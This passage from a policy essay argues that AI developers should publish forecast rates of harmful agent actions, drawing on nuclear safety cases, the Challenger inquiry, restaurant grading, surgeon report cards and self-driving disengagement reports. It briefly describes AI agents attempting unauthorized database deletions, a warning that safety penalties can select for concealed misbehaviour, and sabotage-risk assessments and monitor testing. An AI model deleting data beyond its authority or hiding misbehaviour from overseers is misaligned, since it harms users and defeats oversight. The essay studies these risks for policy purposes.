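Regulators measure the reliability of such a system by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it won't work when the reactor needs it. For Sizewell B, the overall requirement was 1 in 10 million. According to ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the operator typically reached this figure by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the computer system by 1 in 10,000 for a backup system. The justification depended on the claim that the backup was simple hardware without computers, and so was unlikely to fail for the same reason as the computer system.

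A minister told Parliament that the computer system would protect against all faults and the backup only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). This makes sense because the accident rate depends on how often a fault happens as well as how often it gets past the protection. To use invented figures, a fault that happens once a year and gets past both systems once in 10 million times would cause an accident once in 10 million years. A fault that happens once in 10,000 years would cause accidents at the same rate if it got past the computer system alone once in 1,000 times.

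The regulator did not simply accept the figure for the computers. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records another minister saying in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Under ONR's guide, the operator has to show that the developers followed excellent practice throughout, and people independent of the supplier have to examine the finished program. A significant number of faults brings the whole production process into question. Under the 2008 edition, the operator must then establish that similar errors haven't occurred elsewhere, as well as correcting the faults found.

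Under the guide, inspectors should not credit a computer-based system with a failure rate better than about 3 in 10 unless the operator makes a robust case. With the strongest case, the best claim for any single system is 1 in 10,000. Weaker systems that each reduce the risk a little should get a combined credit no better than about 1 in 10 unless the operator justifies each one as a safety system. If an AI developer had five filters that each stop half of all attacks, and multiplied their failure rates to claim that only 1 attack in 32 gets through, a British nuclear inspector would probably reject the calculation.

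When a safety case includes testing, the number of failure-free tests needed depends heavily on the confidence level. ONR wants about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. At 50% confidence, the level engineers use for best estimates, about 7,000 are enough. An AI developer could therefore report a bound less than one-sixth as high from the same failure-free tests by using 50% confidence instead of 99%, so a published figure should always state the confidence level.

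Sizewell B's whole protection system had to meet a requirement of 1 in 10 million, but the operator had to justify only 1 in 1,000 for the software. Much of the evidence for the software figure was about how people had built and checked the program. The designers relied on simple hardware for the rest, so they didn't need a software claim that nobody could support. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that engineers can demonstrate only "quite modest" reliability for software, and recommended that safety cases in general require no more than that.

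Deployers of AI agents can often use safeguards that work even if the agent behaves much worse than forecast, such as a backup that none of the agent's credentials can erase or a bank's fixed limit on payments. A second AI model that reviews the agent's commands offers less assurance, since ONR considers it an open question whether even two separately designed computer systems can be shown to fail independently.

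### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers estimated that a Space Shuttle flight had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in the loss of the vehicle and its crew, while working engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, Feynman asked how the estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

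The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of the vehicles, Challenger and Columbia. The loss rate was therefore about 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. NASA made changes after Challenger, so the flights were not 135 trials of an identical machine, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the managers' figure credible.

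Before the Challenger accident, NASA could have estimated the risk from past flights of solid-fuel rockets. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

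The Shuttle's record could not justify such confidence either. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and by the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before it show only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 8.

For the main engines, people gave Feynman four different estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
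| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate for the space shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions by a single engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so NASA was clearly fixing problems. But Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that NASA hadn't solved.

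He also found that NASA had changed what counted as a failure. The FAA treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI developer can improve its record in the same way by raising the level of severity at which it counts an action as harmful.

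Worse, NASA treated near misses as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Similarly, when a safeguard stops an AI agent from deleting a database, the developer shouldn't count that only as a success for the safeguard, because it also shows that the agent attempts such deletions. This is a good reason to count harmful actions whether or not they cause damage.

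NASA management's figure was meant to reassure. It was not based on flight records, and engineers had no way to meet it as a target. Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to convince the government of its success to keep its funding, or that managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Both problems could also arise at AI companies. A law could reduce the second by requiring the people who ran the tests to sign the forecast and the developer to disclose any large disagreement among the testers.

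### Where the numbers in AI safety cases come from

The first papers on safety cases for advanced AI, published in 2024, mostly described what the arguments should look like. Researchers have since tried to assign probabilities to those arguments.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to put a number on their confidence in an *inability argument*, which claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause a certain harm, in this case through misuse for hacking. They found it challenging to quantify their confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses that developers could then fix. They also suggest how to decide which possible objections to investigate first, and how to explain the remaining doubt to the executives who decide on a release.

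Other researchers build *risk models*, which break the path from an AI model to real damage into steps and estimate each one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, applies this approach to hacking. In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from companies. They get into the company network in 30% of attempts, and from there they reach the important systems 2% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it. When they reach those systems, the company pays half the time. The criminals therefore succeed 3 times a year without AI and 15 times with it, so the AI adds 12 successful attacks a year.

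A model like this can show which tests would be most useful. Here the risk estimate depends above all on how much the AI helps criminals move through a network, so a developer should test that ability first. The SaferAI paper also argues that a shared risk model would let different researchers' evaluations build on one another. For a misuse forecast, such a model would estimate how much damage successful jailbreaks are likely to do, which a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure.

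Nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate rates, so researchers use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to the 1960s and notes that structured elicitation is standard in high-stakes fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

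If the experts' estimates in the invented example ranged from 4% to 30% for the step inside the network, the model would add between 3 and 42 attacks a year. A developer should publish that range, because the single figure of 12 looks far more certain than it is.

Averaging more opinions won't correct a mistake that all the experts share. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. If the news leads all of them to overestimate the probability of each of three steps by a factor of three, the final figure will be 27 times too high. The news coverage is then a common cause of their errors, like the credential in the fault tree. Experts on AI-enabled attacks also have few outcomes to learn from, unlike engineers who estimate how often a valve sticks.

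Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that few people understand both AI development and the area where the harm would occur, and that they are expensive to consult. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of an expert panel, as Barrett and colleagues do for the individual steps of their argument. Workshop participants were interested in this but worried that nobody had validated it for AI risk. One existing method had been tested on tasks such as clinical classification, which are much less ambiguous than AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* cites a study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Ten copies of one model are also closer to one expert than to ten, for the reason ONR gives about copies of a program.

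*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on both the AI safety-case papers and the older literature on probabilistic risk analysis. Engineers in that older literature could look up failure rates for many components, which AI researchers can't yet do. As developers measure more rates of the kind discussed in earlier sections, they can replace some of the experts' guesses in risk models with data. Until then, anyone who publishes an estimate should say which inputs were measured and which came from judgment.

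### Words or numbers

Anthropic has published several long reports on catastrophic risks from its models, mostly stating its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible".

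These reports have much of the structure of a safety case. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists numbered claims with evidence for each. One claim is about what to expect before testing, based on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and how hard researchers find it to produce a coherently misaligned model on purpose. Another is based on the company's alignment tests of the model.

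Outsiders can challenge such a case even though it has no numbers. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe "very low". After seeing some unpublished material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim and that the analysis had significant problems with rigor. But METR could only dispute the reasoning, because "very low" is compatible with almost any outcome and no later event could show it was wrong.

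In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the company thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company was less sure of its "low" rating for automated research because its models had reached the top of its best tests. The commentary treats that rating as unchanged, though METR had described the February rating as "very low". Numbers would have made clear whether the estimate had gone up, and Anthropic could have shown its reduced confidence as a wider range.

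There are still good reasons to prefer words to numbers. A probability based on judgment looks the same as one based on measurement, and people will quote it without its conditions. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was more misleading than "low" would have been. ONR notes that, under an international standard, software reliability is usually a qualitative matter, and Barrett and colleagues had trouble quantifying their confidence even in a narrow argument.

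Anthropic's report also contains an example of how a precise figure can be wrong. The Next Web reported that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on a large set of contractors' chats for eleven months. If Anthropic had estimated the risk from those chats by multiplying the rate of dangerous requests by the share that the filters missed in tests, the result would have been far too low, because the filters were catching nothing. More of those tests would not have revealed the error, which was to assume that the filters were on.

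The best argument for numbers is that they reveal disagreement. Feynman could find a thousandfold gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers only because both had given figures. If both had said the risk was low, they might have kept believing they agreed.

Stating risks as numbers also lets readers add them up. Anthropic (2025) identified several possible routes to sabotage, each with a similar, low level of risk. If "low" means one in a million, ten such routes carry a total risk of about one in 100,000, which is still very low. If it means 1 in 200, the total is about 5%. The same problem arises when a company releases many models, each rated low-risk.

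Critics can fairly object that nobody will be able to check an estimate of catastrophic risk against outcomes. If a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance and no catastrophe happens, that is very little evidence that the estimate was right. But the estimate usually depends on smaller predictions that people can check, such as how often an agent uses a credential without permission or how many planted attacks a monitor catches. If a developer is repeatedly wrong about these, its estimate of catastrophic risk deserves less trust.

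The FAA's scale offers a compromise. Most of its bands cover a factor of 100, so engineers can use them without claiming much precision, but others can still dispute a rating of "remote" because the term has a defined range. An AI developer could define "very low" as, for example, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year, and state whether the rating rests mainly on measurements or on judgment. If it couldn't place the risk within a band that wide, it could list the rate as unknown, as European drug labels do for some side effects.

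## How publishing a rate changes behavior

The argument's third premise is that publishing an estimate leads to better decisions. The best evidence comes from outside AI, where governments have published performance figures for restaurants, heart surgeons and self-driving cars. People changed their behavior in response, though not always in the way the governments wanted.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

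In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection: A for a score of 90 to 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants hadn't had to show customers the results. A new rule required them to put the card in the window, though display was voluntary in cities that had not yet adopted the rule.

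*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100.

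Scores still rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, but this may not mean that compulsion adds little. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. The county also inspected and graded every restaurant in the same way, whereas an AI developer that publishes voluntarily chooses its own tests and format.

Some of the improvement in scores probably came from lenient inspectors. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. To check whether hygiene itself had improved, they used hospital records and estimated that mandatory grades had reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

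That estimate, famous among researchers who study disclosure, has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected data for a much longer period and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the cards. The main cause was apparently contamination at a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling when grading began. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, they found much the same "effect", though none of those counties had changed their grading policies.

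In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of the south, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. A shared outbreak seems a simpler explanation for the similar declines than a grading policy that was equally effective in counties without it. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) continued the dispute in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

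Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The evidence therefore supports the claim that customers and restaurants respond to grades, but not the claim that grades prevented illness. If an AI developer's published rate fell, it would be similarly unclear whether actual harm had fallen too. Evidence from outside the developer, such as customers' own records of lost data, would help to answer that question.

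### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse than they were. But a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the state's database contains, and could improve their published rate by turning away patients whose extra risk the adjustment missed.

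Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before treatment, then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients did not, so the population as a whole hadn't become healthier, and surgeons were instead operating on different people.

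To measure the effect on health, Dranove and colleagues followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. Among patients who had been in the hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Hospital spending went up for both groups.

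Yet the death rate among bypass patients, the kind of figure the states published, fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had seen a similar fall and concluded that report cards saved lives.

The report cards did some good because more of the sickest heart attack patients reached teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The study covers only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run effects could be positive if poor surgeons leave the field or improve. They advise reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who receive an optional operation. The equivalent for an AI agent is to count outcomes over all requested tasks, including those the agent refuses.

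### What counts as a disengagement

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the times when the car handed back control or the test driver took over. In practice, each company decided what to count, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

Apple's reports on its self-driving cars show how much a rate can depend on what is counted. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple recorded 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. In July 2018, it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in the next 56,135 miles. That is one every 2,005 miles, a rate about 6,000 times lower. The cars may have improved over those months, but not by nearly that much.

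Apple reported one disengagement every 118 miles for 2019, according to Fortune (2021). Its full count for the previous period averaged one every 1.1 miles, so by that measure its cars had become about 100 times better, but they had become 17 times worse if compared with that period's count of important disengagements only. Waymo (2019) reported one every 11,017 miles for 2018. Its cars were probably well ahead of Apple's, but no one could tell from these reports by how much.

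*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some other manufacturers left out occasions when they thought the driver had taken over unnecessarily. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, pointed out that a company could also log easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing in another state.

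The measure could even have made testing more dangerous, because a company could have improved its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its abilities, such as a construction zone, and each of these sensible takeovers made its record look worse.

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a driver takes over because a malfunction leaves the system unable to drive reliably. Companies had lobbied for this narrower measure, and they will presumably still have some say in what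 counts as a malfunction. The state also proposed collecting the notices that police issue when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. A company can't reduce the number of these notices by changing its own definitions.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, for AI generally, records useful for monitoring one system may be useless for ranking several. A fair ranking requires counting the same events for each system, over a comparable amount of use and under similar conditions. Forecasts that use a common definition and unit could meet the first two requirements. The third is harder to meet because customers may give one company's model riskier work than another's.

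### Who would read the forecasts

Diners responded to a letter grade in the window, which they saw as they chose where to eat. Before 1998, inspection scores existed but had no effect on revenue. A forecast deep inside a long system card would probably have as little effect on most chatbot users. Even easily available ratings don't always have much effect. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led people to choose better nursing homes, but only minimally.

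Businesses that deploy agents are more likely to use published rates, because they can pay someone to compare forecasts and they know what an unauthorized deletion would cost them. Insurers could use the same figures to set premiums.

The developer's staff may react most strongly to a published rate. Dranove and colleagues mention surveys in which report cards had little influence on decisions, but also one in which 63% of heart surgeons said report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for surgery. People care about a figure with their name on it even if few customers read it. That could lead an AI company to fix a dangerous model, or to find an easier way to improve the figure.

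### Lowering the rate without improving the model

The table uses invented figures to show how four changes would affect the published rate of a coding agent that makes an average of 10 unauthorized deletions in 100,000 tasks. Of these tasks, 90,000 are routine and account for an average of 1.8 deletions, while 10,000 involve important databases and account for the other 8.2. None of the changes makes the agent more careful with the tasks it accepts.

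| Change | Closest precedent | Deletions reported per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Stop counting the 4 in 10 deletions that a backup reverses | Apple's "important" disengagements | 6 |
| Use a grader that misses 4 in 10 deletions | Inspectors who turned an 89 into a 90 | 6 |
| Add 100,000 easy tasks, with one deletion among them | Freeway miles | 5.5 |
| Refuse half the tasks that involve important databases | Surgeons who avoided sicker patients | 6.2 |
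| All four | | 1.3 |

Refusals differ from the other changes because they prevent some deletions by the agent. They help if customers then do the work by hand and make fewer mistakes than the agent would have. But if customers give the work to a less careful agent, total deletions may rise while the first developer's record improves. Publishing the share of tasks refused next to the rate of harmful actions would at least let readers see when a better rate comes with more refusals.

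Outsiders can catch the other three changes more easily if they can see the definition, test the grader and compare the mix of tasks with the previous year's. A developer could still lower its published rate by a few percent without anyone noticing, but most customers could tolerate distortions of that size. Most of the benefit of a law would come from preventing large distortions.

### The changing figures for Astra

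A developer can also publish several different figures for the same model without intending to mislead. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post with a table of test results. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that several results had changed within hours, and that some had changed again by the following evening.

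| Result | First version | Later on September 3 | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, difficult mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, difficult mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor by the first version and about a fifth as often by the second.

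OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the software around it and the test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. It was considering restoring the 5.5% on the hacking test because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers couldn't buy. The changes didn't all favor OpenAI, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a medical test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common because settings are still shifting in the last days before a launch.

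The explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to treat the figures with caution. A variation of two percentage points hardly matters for a score of 83%, but it is about half of a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card leaves out nearly all details of the hallucination test, including the number of test items. That number would help to explain the change. If the two figures came from independent runs of fewer than about 475 items each, the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance. If each run had several thousand items, something about the model, the settings or the grader must have changed.

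Chen wants companies to say what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a result. The same rule would suit forecasts in a public registry.

### Objections and replies

#### False precision

Opponents can argue that a forecast, like a probability in a safety case, may look more certain than it is. The Astra episode supports this argument. If a few percentage points of variation are normal, OpenAI should not have published the 4.2% figure without mentioning that variation.

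This is a good objection to single figures but a much weaker one to ranges. A range of 2% to 6% would have been more informative to customers than either figure. A record of past forecasts, like the one OpenAI has begun for consumer chat, would help customers judge whether a new range is too narrow.

Broad bands like those on European drug labels also avoid false precision. But they create an incentive to land just inside a better band, as the cluster of restaurants at exactly 90 shows. A developer with an estimate of 10.5 per 100,000 would be tempted to find a reason to report 9.9, which would change its label from "rare" to "very rare". Publishing the estimate along with the band would reduce the benefit of doing so.

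#### Penalizing the developers who look hardest

Suppose two models each take 10 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks. One developer's monitoring catches nine of them and the other's catches three. The careful developer will publish a rate three times as high, and may lose customers because of it. Similarly, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) warns in its subtitle that safety penalties "can select for concealed misbehavior".

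A common procedure would remove much of this disadvantage because both developers would have to use a grader of known sensitivity. Outsiders could then repeat the count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audits in which third parties with secure access to private information verify a developer's claims. If an auditor regraded the second developer's tasks and found nine harmful actions where the developer had reported three, a regulator could penalize the undercount rather than the rate itself. This would give developers a reason to look harder for harmful actions.

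Developers might also train their models to do well on the common procedure without making them safer in other situations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that making more test prompts public makes it harder to show that developers haven't trained on them. Auditors could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. Random samples of real tasks are harder to game, because training a model to behave well on them teaches it the behavior its customers need.

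#### Legal exposure

A published forecast of 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks is written evidence that the developer expected deletions. A customer who loses a database could quote the forecast in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to test less or to describe the results vaguely.

US securities law deals with a similar problem. Companies used to avoid publishing financial forecasts partly because shareholders could sue when the forecasts turned out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that the company knew they were false.

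An AI law could similarly say that an honest forecast is not in itself proof of negligence, and that a developer isn't liable merely because its forecast was wrong. The customer could still sue over the deletion. But the law shouldn't copy the securities rule exactly, because a developer that had barely tested its model might sincerely believe an estimate that was far too low. Protection should require both good faith and following the common procedure. A developer that measured 200 deletions per 100,000 tasks and forecast 10 would then have no protection.

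#### Helping attackers

Criminals could use a table of success rates for different attacks to choose which model to target and how. The danger is greatest when the developer publishes the method along with the rate. The MLCommons paper warns that exact prompts and reusable templates can make misuse easier. It recommends publishing overall results and giving affected organizations and authorized reviewers controlled access to the details.

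The same division would work for forecasts. Publishing a rate of accidental deletions gives attackers almost no useful information. They would learn a little more from an overall success rate for prompt injection, but they could learn much the same by making a few attempts. For help with biological weapons, even the relative weakness of different models might be useful to people seeking such help, so developers could file those figures confidentially with a regulator.

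Customers can't use confidential figures to choose a model, so in those categories the benefit depends entirely on whether the regulator has the staff and authority to act on them. The exception also needs limits, because a developer with embarrassing results will be tempted to call them dangerous to publish.

#### Reassurance about the wrong harms

Developers can measure minor harms much more accurately than catastrophic ones. A table with 20 low, well-documented rates may therefore leave readers confident about a model whose worst possible failures nobody has measured. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related problem called "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little to improve safety.

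When grading restaurants, Los Angeles inspectors could deduct points for cockroaches or a dirty toilet, but not for contamination at the ranch that supplied the eggs. A diner who saw an A in the window during the outbreak might reasonably but mistakenly have assumed that dishes made with raw egg were safe.

Developers could reduce the problem by listing the most severe harms first in a forecast and stating what they know about each. OpenAI could have given the upper bound of 1 in 18,000 along with its count of zero for severity 4 actions by Astra. If a developer has no meaningful estimate, it could say so and describe the safeguards it relies on instead.

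Some readers would still look only at the numbers. Developers might also move staff from harms they can't measure to harms whose rates they must report, much as surgeons shifted toward patients who would improve their published rates. A forecast wouldn't reveal this shift, so regulators would need another way to check how much work a developer is doing on catastrophic risks.

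## Current law and the ways a requirement could be written

The argument's fourth premise is that requiring developers to publish forecasts works better than leaving publication voluntary, and better than the other measures a legislature could enact. Nobody can test this on an existing requirement, because neither the EU nor any of the three US states with laws on advanced AI requires developers to state a rate of harmful actions. But those laws show how much a forecast would add, and a legislature could reuse some of their wording.

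### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could do widespread damage across the EU. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code. Its chapter on these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who follow the code to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. They must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

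The code allows the estimate to be a number, a score such as "moderate", or a pair of ratings such as low likelihood and high impact. A developer can therefore comply without saying anything that later events could contradict. The estimates also cover broad categories of harm, so a deployer couldn't use even a numerical one to find out how often a coding agent deletes files.

The code's rules on timing come closer to a forecast. Developers have to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin, which should reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer will find it hard to measure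 that accuracy if its past assessments only rated risks with words like "moderate".

These estimates go into a Model Report with the results of the relevant tests. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. It gets at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test and can ask for more. Five examples can illustrate a test but are too few to verify a rate. If a grader wrongly passed one output in 1,000, a sample of five would include such an error only about 0.5% of the time. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

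The AI Act's timetable allows the Commission to start fining developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that the AI Office needed many more staff, and supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people. The code allows developers to use either words or numbers, so even a well-staffed office would struggle to fine one for using words.

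### The state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with a law that takes effect the same day. All three laws apply to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

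The three states also define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The laws set numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, so one developer could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as material and another could ignore it.

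California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The developer can put the summary in a system card, and the law encourages but does not require further disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

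| Law or bill | Status | Rate of harmful actions | Risk assessment | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | No | Probability and severity, in words or numbers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | In force since January 2026 | No | Published summary, catastrophic risks only | 15 days |
| New York | In force from January 2027 | No | As in California | 72 hours |
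| Illinois | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | As in California, with an outside audit | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | No | As in Illinois, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers | 72 hours |

The California and New York legislatures both found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information. But the laws they passed let each developer choose its own methods, thresholds and format, so two developers' reports may still be impossible to compare. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called California's law, SB 53, "very light-touch" compared with an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

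### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft published in June, which already included provisions for transparency reports, incident reports and licensed outside verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee.

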